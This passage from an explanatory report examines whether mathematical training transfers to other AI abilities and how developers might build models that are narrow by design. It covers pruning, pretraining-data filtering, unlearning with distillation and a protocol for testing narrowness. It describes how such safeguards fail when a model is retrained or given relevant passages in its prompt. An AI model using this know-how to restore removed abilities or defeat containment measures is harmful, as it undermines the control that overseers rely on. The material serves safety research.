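Sol and Fable 5 had scored 83.0% and 87.8% on FrontierMath's revised Tier 4, so very strong mathematics did not make them good independent researchers, though it could still have improved their research. Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than models would have a year earlier, but nobody has run the task on a model that differs only in its mathematical training.

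METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a comparable gap in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations of public models on skills useful for AI research. Some of the tests depended on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ordinary office work also remains hard for models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

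These weaknesses are in work that a program cannot easily grade. Developers mostly reward models on tasks that are easy to check, and the models are strongest on those tasks. Broad transfer would tend to close this gap, so the fact that it persists is some evidence against very strong transfer from mathematics. It is equally evidence against very strong transfer from code, on which developers train just as heavily.

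### Whether the abilities rise together

Models that score higher in mathematics also tend to score higher on other benchmarks. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations to measure how similarly models rank on different benchmarks, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they have no correlation. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

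METR compared subjects in another way. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, on which the model succeeds half the time. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the chance of success on a task of length t follows a logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β log₂(h/t))),

where h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. (METR adds a correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests.) For benchmarks without detailed results, METR assumed β = 0.6, which means that doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

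By this measure, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in mathematics contests, science questions and programming. Their horizons for operating a computer or browsing websites were 40 to 100 times shorter. Under the formula, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes in mathematics and 2 minutes in computer use would have an 83% chance of solving a 16-minute mathematical problem and a 14% chance of completing a 16-minute computer task.

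The horizons thus differed greatly in length but were growing at similar rates, with computer use about two years behind. Part of the gap may have had little to do with planning, since the paper on OSWorld, one of the computer-use tests, attributed 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR doubted that this could explain the equally poor results on WebArena, the website test. The figures are also rough, because METR had to estimate human timings for many benchmarks.

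The computer-use gap had narrowed considerably by late 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, and OpenAI promotes it as the world's best model for computer use. Because OpenAI worked on that skill directly, the improvement is weak evidence about whether training on mathematics contributed.

### How separate training can produce the correlation

Newer models are usually trained with more computing power, better pretraining data and more reinforcement learning of every kind. Any two abilities that benefit from these will improve together, even if training on one does not improve the other.

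A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let G be everything that improves a model across the board, and let u and v be the effects of training aimed specifically at mathematics and at agentic tasks. The model's mathematical ability is G + u, and its agentic ability is G + τu + v, where τ is the fraction of the mathematical training that transfers. Suppose u and v vary independently between models, each with a variance of 1. The correlation between the two abilities is then

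(Var(G) + τ) / √((Var(G) + 1)(Var(G) + τ² + 1)).

| Models compared | Var(G) | Correlation, no transfer (τ = 0) | Correlation, half transfers (τ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many years of releases | 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Releases from one period | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Identical apart from special training | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

The variances are invented, but across a wide range of models the correlation is high whether or not anything transfers, so Epoch's figure of 0.68 is compatible with either case. Comparing models of the same age gives better evidence of whether anything transfers, and comparing models that differ only in their special training gives the best evidence.

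Epoch AI warns about this problem in its own data. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark will rank models that far apart in the same order. Epoch adds, in a shorter account of the analysis, that current models do differ on some highly correlated benchmarks, including FrontierMath.

Developers' wealth would still be a confounder if the comparison were limited to one period. The richest developers can afford a lot of both mathematical training and agent training, so u and v would rise together even among models of the same age.

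Capabilities can improve in parallel without transfer between them. In METR's data, the time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software also grew exponentially, doubling about every 20 months, though the software presumably did not learn to drive from training on mathematics. Steady investment alone can produce such growth, so similar curves for mathematics and computer use are poor evidence that progress in one causes progress in the other.

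The timing of recent progress fits this explanation too. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers had deliberately targeted. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that it ran without external tools. Recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that setup. Strong transfer should have accelerated progress there too, but Epoch had only about a year of earlier data and could easily have missed a change.

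### One general ability or many

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that remains after allowing for general improvement. It uses principal components, weighted combinations of benchmark scores chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well across the benchmarks.

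The second component separates models that are better at agentic tasks from those that are better at mathematics. It gives positive weights to tests of office work, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to FrontierMath Tier 4 and two vision tests. Claude models from 2024 and 2025 scored highest on it and GPT-5 scored lowest. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding in that period, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

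This component was only borderline significant, and it depends partly on estimated scores. Many models had not been run on some of the tests, so Epoch filled in the gaps using the scores of similar models. That procedure tends to make the data look more orderly than they are and may have exaggerated the first component. However, the contrast between agentic and mathematical models matches Lee's later figures for different models, Astra and Fable 5.1.

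The article offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but the article treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation.

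Developers invest heavily in reinforcement learning environments for particular industries, which suggests that training on mathematics and code does not prepare models for that work. But the spending could also make sense if transfer were considerable, because a developer competing for customers would pay for small gains in reliability in their line of work.

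## Attempts to build models that are good only at mathematics

A developer should be able to build a model that is superb at mathematics and poor at everything else if a model's abilities are mostly separate, but a narrow system may never match a general one if they all depend on one general ability. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, leave open which view is right. They note that the best models at mathematics and coding also know about Roman history and home cooking, and that most specialist models are general models with some extra training. They would like narrower models for efficiency and safety. A narrow system may have fewer dangerous capabilities, be easier to understand and verify, and be easier to control, since acting autonomously in the world takes a wide range of skills.

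"Narrow" can describe a model's training, its abilities or the way people use it. Narrow post-training means training the model only on mathematics after ordinary pretraining, as Huan and colleagues did with Qwen3-14B-Base. Narrow capability means the model is good at mathematics and bad at other things, however people prompt it. Narrow use means the developer restricts the model to mathematical work, for example by accepting only theorem statements and returning only proofs. If somebody copies the weights and removes those restrictions, only narrow capability still offers protection.

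### Why rewarding only mathematics does not make a model narrow

Pretraining on a large body of text gives a model some ability to write code, follow instructions and make plans. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone usually preserves these abilities and sometimes improves them.

This argument does not depend on positive transfer. Huan and colleagues' model would still have been able to write programs even if mathematical training had added nothing to its programming ability. Preserved abilities are a problem for a developer who wants a model that lacks them, but not for one who considers the base model safe and only wants to avoid making it more capable outside mathematics.

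Some training recipes make a model worse outside mathematics, but a low score after training is weak evidence that the model has lost an ability. Ren and colleagues' model would have looked fairly narrow early in SFT, when its coding score fell, but more training on the same mathematics restored the score.

The argument is weaker for abilities the base model never had. A small model that cannot complete an agentic task before mathematical training has no such ability to preserve. But frontier developers start from base models that already have much knowledge and skill.

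### Systems trained on mathematics from scratch

The best reply is to leave out the broad pretraining. A network that has never seen ordinary text has no knowledge of people, websites or programming languages for mathematical training to preserve or build on. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. It comes close to what Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind, because its training data contained no problems written by people.

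AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that uses fixed rules to derive new facts from known ones. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine derives everything it can from the premises without reaching a proof. The language model then proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC. This splits the triangle into two halves with matching sides, so the engine can finish the proof.

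Trinh and colleagues used the engine to generate the training data.

1. They sampled nearly a billion random sets of geometric premises.
2. The engine derived the consequences of each set.
3. For each consequence, a program traced the derivation back to the premises it needed.
4. If a proof used a point that the statement of the theorem did not need, the program treated that point as an added construction, which the language model could learn to propose.

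This produced more than 100 million different theorems with proofs. The language model trained on all of them, then again on the roughly 9% that contained added constructions.

AlphaGeometry, which combines a symbolic deduction engine with a language model trained only on geometry, solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The engine solved 14 on its own and 15 when GPT-4 proposed the points to add to the diagram. On this task, the geometry model was far more useful than GPT-4, a much broader model.

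Google DeepMind has since built two more specialist systems. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues described AlphaGeometry2 in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025), and the company announced AlphaProof in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

| System | Training data | Components | Output language | Reported tests outside mathematics |
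|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 100 million generated geometry proofs | Language model trained from scratch; symbolic engine | Geometry notation | None |
| AlphaGeometry2 | About ten times as much generated geometry | Language model with Gemini's architecture, trained from scratch; faster engine | Larger geometry notation | None |
| AlphaProof | About a million problems translated from ordinary language, plus the proofs it found | Pretrained language model; AlphaZero reinforcement learning | Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check | None in the 2024 announcement |

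AlphaGeometry's notation describes points, lines, circles and the relations between them. It cannot express emails, computer programs or even geometric inequalities, so the lack of tests outside the system's domain matters less than it would for a model that writes English. AlphaGeometry's capabilities are narrow unless it is trained on something else.

AlphaGeometry is weaker evidence that a narrow *learned* model can be strong. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random also solved 25 of the 30 problems, and that choosing them with heuristics solved 28. The engines and search budgets may have differed, so this does not prove that AlphaGeometry's language model learned nothing useful, but it suggests that a good engine and plenty of search can account for most of a system's success in olympiad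 geometry. Few other parts of mathematics have such a powerful engine.

AlphaGeometry2 used the network design of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, but not what Gemini had learned in training. Chervonyi and colleagues extended the system's notation for stating problems to cover 88% of the IMO geometry problems set from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%, and the system solved 84% of all the problems from those years. Someone still had to translate each problem into the notation. To automate this, the researchers gave an ordinary Gemini model a few dozen examples, had it translate each problem five times, and asked it to combine the results. This worked for 33 of the 44 problems that the notation could express.

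A system that accepts problems in English needs a component that can process English, even if its prover handles only geometry. A developer could keep that component separate from the prover, or have people translate the problems into formal language, as Google DeepMind did for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

AlphaProof covers much more of mathematics. A version of Gemini fine-tuned for the task translated about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each statement, and its language model trained further on every proof that passed the checker. At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, and the two systems together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

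AlphaProof does not test the reply about broad pretraining, because its language model was already pretrained and the announcement does not specify on what. AlphaProof is used only for mathematics, but its capability outside mathematics is unknown. If its pretraining included ordinary text or code, the network may have abilities that it cannot use while searching over Lean proof steps. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the researchers acknowledged limitations on other forms of difficult problems, but such limitations would not establish that the network is capable only of mathematics.

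Starting from a broad model can also reduce the amount of task-specific training data a developer needs. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes InternGeometry, an agent built on a general language model. It solved 44 of 50 IMO geometry problems, including all those AlphaGeometry2 had solved and two more. It was trained on 13,000 examples, about 0.004% of the number used for AlphaGeometry2. That count excludes the vast text used to pretrain the language model, but a developer who already has such a model does not have to repeat the pretraining. General-purpose models have since reached gold-medal level on the full IMO.

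### Present ability and ease of later training

A system that can do only mathematics might still be a good starting point for learning something else. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this idea in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*. They trained language models first on artificial strings of symbols, a step they call pre-pretraining, and then on English. They compared several kinds of string.

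| Training strings | Example | Effect on learning English |
|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets of one kind | ((())) | Helped |
| Nested brackets of many kinds | ([{}]) | Helped |
| Brackets that close in any order | ([{])} | Helped most |
| A sequence followed by its copy | 123123 | No help |
| Random symbols | None | Harmed |

In the largest experiment, a model with a billion parameters trained on about 1.63 billion tokens of English. Another copy trained first on about 30 million tokens of brackets that could close in any order, and then on English. It reached the same loss on English after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. Each token of brackets replaced about 17 tokens of English. Too much bracket training, however, made English harder to learn.

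Brackets and sentences both contain dependencies between distant items, since an opening bracket needs a closing one and a subject needs a verb that agrees with it. To test whether a model reuses what it learned from brackets, the researchers took a smaller model and identified the half of its attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that mattered most for brackets. After this model had learned English, they switched off the other half. The remaining heads modelled English better than randomly chosen sets of the same size, so the model was still relying on components it had developed for brackets.

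A model trained only on strings of brackets cannot use English, and a test of its current abilities would correctly show that it is narrow, but it learns English faster than a new network does. Formal proofs have a much richer structure than strings of brackets, so a system trained on them might have a larger head start. It might also have none, because the copying strings were highly structured too and training on them did not help.

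For containment, a saving of 33% is a far smaller concern than an ability that returns after a few hundred updates. The model with the head start still needed about a billion tokens of English, and anyone who can supply that much text and computing power could train a new model almost as easily.

### Whether a narrow skill needs broad training

Training from scratch could also fail because some skills may be hard to learn without others. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with strings of ones and zeros. In each of four simple tasks, a network had to decide whether a particular set of four digits contained an odd number of ones. In the combined task, it had to do the same for all 16 digits together.

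Of 40 networks trained on the combined task alone, none had learned it after two billion examples. When the training also included the simple tasks, 27 of 40 learned it, typically within 200 million examples. A network that can already solve each group of four digits only has to combine four answers, which is much easier than finding the rule for all 16 digits directly.

The extra training in this experiment consisted of parts of the final task. The equivalent in mathematics would be training on arithmetic and algebra before olympiad problems. The result is not evidence that a mathematics model also needs to train on unrelated subjects such as cooking or history. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text. AlphaGeometry shows that English is unnecessary for one branch of mathematics. But research that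 depends on reading papers and understanding loosely stated problems probably requires some general language ability.

### Pruning a general model

A developer could instead start with a general model and remove whatever is unnecessary for mathematics, for example by pruning, which removes parts of the network. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, using Python files as the narrow domain.

1. They estimated how much the model's loss on Python would change without each neuron.
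2. They removed the neurons with the smallest estimated effect.
3. They trained the remaining network on Python to recover the lost performance.

For a given size and loss, pruning followed by recovery training took less data than training a small network from scratch or distilling one from a larger Llama model. But after the recovery training, removing parts at random worked about as well as using scores to choose them. The knowledge needed for Python was evidently not confined to neurons that the scores could identify. Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python, so the experiment shows how to make a smaller specialist but not whether it lost its other abilities.

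They did test for lost abilities in small networks that had learned two separate families of digit tasks. After pruning for one family, they could often recover some performance on the other with a little training. They then trained on the wanted family before pruning, with a penalty that pushes all the weights of an unneeded neuron towards zero. After that, they could not recover performance on the unwanted family at any level of pruning.

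Nobody has shown that this works for a model that is strong at mathematics. In the Llama experiment, the penalty slightly worsened performance on Python, so it seems likely to worsen mathematics somewhat too. The damage could be much larger if mathematics and programming share components, because the penalty would then either preserve both or damage both.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Another approach is to prevent a model from learning unwanted material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed text on biological threats. They used publicly available knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

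1. A language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 relevant documents.
2. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. More than 91% of the pretraining documents passed without further checks.
3. In the strong version, the researchers removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pretraining data. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage of training and let some of them back in.

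The filtered models scored at about chance when judging each possible answer separately, and their general benchmark scores did not drop noticeably. They also resisted retraining on biological-threat text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps.

The models did well, however, when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to use it when it was supplied. Adding a safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of unwanted subjects, stopped the models from using such passages. But no model withstood retraining combined with a relevant passage in the prompt.

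To build a mathematics-only model, a developer would have to remove almost everything except mathematics from the data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed only a small part of it. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Planning and persuasion resemble these tendencies, since examples of them appear in novels, emails, news and even mathematical discussions.

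Code is easier to identify than planning, but removing it could reduce mathematical skill. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was much more accurate when it wrote solutions in Python than in ordinary language. The benchmarks in *Deep Ignorance* do not test long mathematical solutions, so they give little indication of how much a broad filter would reduce mathematical skill.

Resistance to retraining would probably also be weaker for code. O'Brien and colleagues argue that expert data could become an attacker's main bottleneck, and cite a cost of over $200,000 to create the collection that supplied their biology data and tests. Anyone who wants to restore a model's programming ability can download vast amounts of code for free.

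### Unlearning followed by distillation

Developers can also train an existing model to stop using an ability, which is called unlearning, but the model may keep the ability internally. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a model that was meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

Researchers first trained a model without showing it multiplication or division. They then trained two networks to copy its outputs. One had previously learned all four operations, and the other started with random weights. Both came to behave almost exactly like the original, but the first relearned multiplication much faster. Models that give the same answers on every test can therefore differ greatly in how easily someone can restore a missing ability.

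Lee and colleagues use this result in a method called UNDO.

1. **Unlearn.** They train the model to be as uncertain as possible on multiplication and division while preserving addition and subtraction.
2. **Add noise.** They make a damaged copy by shrinking the weights and mixing in random numbers. If θ stands for the weights and N for the noise, the new weights are (1 − α)θ + αβN, where α controls the amount of damage and β the scale of the noise.
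3. **Distil.** They train the damaged copy to match the outputs of the model from the first step, until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the wanted skills or has gone once through the pretraining data.

More damage makes the unwanted skill harder to restore, but repairing the model's other skills then takes more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining required. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the data.

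How well the model keeps the skills it is meant to retain depends heavily on the unlearning method used in the first step. One method left the model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. Another left it with 62% and 6.8%. In a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues removed knowledge related to dangerous weapons from Gemma-2-2B, and the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average. They attribute the drop to too little repair training, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

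To make a model good only at mathematics, a developer would have to remove programming, planning and many other abilities without removing the reasoning that mathematics shares with them. The arithmetic experiment is mildly encouraging because its method separated multiplication from addition, even though the two are closely related. But those models were small and the tasks were simple to define. A habit such as checking each step would be harder to separate, because removing it from programming could easily remove it from proofs.

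The order of training also matters. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking on an unfiltered model. Reinforcement learning on mathematics after unlearning might restore the removed abilities in the same way. It would be safer to finish the mathematical training first, then remove the unwanted abilities and measure how much mathematical ability remains.

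### Testing a claim that a model is narrow

A convincing test has to measure what the model can do now, what it can do with help, and what it could soon learn. These experiments suggest the following protocol.

1. **Define the excluded abilities.** The developer lists them in advance, with a maximum acceptable score for each. The list might include writing programs, carrying out long plans, predicting what people believe and persuading them. "Bad at everything else" is too vague to test.

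2. **Test before and after mathematical training.** The tester uses the same questions each time, shows a few worked examples of the expected format, and allows many attempts. Testing at several points during training would reveal a temporary drop like the one in Ren and colleagues' experiment.

3. **Test with tools.** The tester gives the model a code interpreter, a search engine and documents that contain the needed facts. A model that knows no biology but can apply a biology paper is not narrow in any useful sense. If the model can read only a formal notation, the tester should also connect it to a general model that translates for it, and run that general model alone for comparison.

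4. **Retrain the model briefly.** The tester fine-tunes separate copies on each excluded ability, tries several learning rates and reports the highest score at each number of steps. Lee and colleagues used up to 500 steps in their arithmetic and language experiments, while O'Brien and colleagues went up to 10,000. The final test should combine retraining with tools, since that combination defeated every safeguard in *Deep Ignorance*.

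5. **Measure the mathematics again.** A model that has lost its programming ability along with most of its mathematics is no achievement.

The retraining scores need two comparison models. One should have had the unwanted ability merely suppressed, and the other should never have learned it. Lee and colleagues combine the results in a measure of robustness:

R = (P(candidate) − P(suppressed)) / (P(never learned) − P(suppressed)),

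where P is a model's score on the excluded ability after the same amount of retraining. Suppose that 500 steps of programming practice bring the suppressed model to 40%, the model that never learned programming to 4% and the candidate to 13%. Then R is (13 − 40)/(4 − 40), or 0.75. A value of 1 means that the candidate is as hard to retrain as the model that never had the ability, and 0 means that removal achieved no more than suppression.

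Huan and colleagues' GRPO model would fail the second step because it writes working programs and follows instructions. AlphaGeometry would score zero on that step, but only because it cannot read the questions. Retraining it on code or English and comparing it with a new network of the same size trained on the same data would show whether learning from 100 million geometry proofs had made either one easier to learn.
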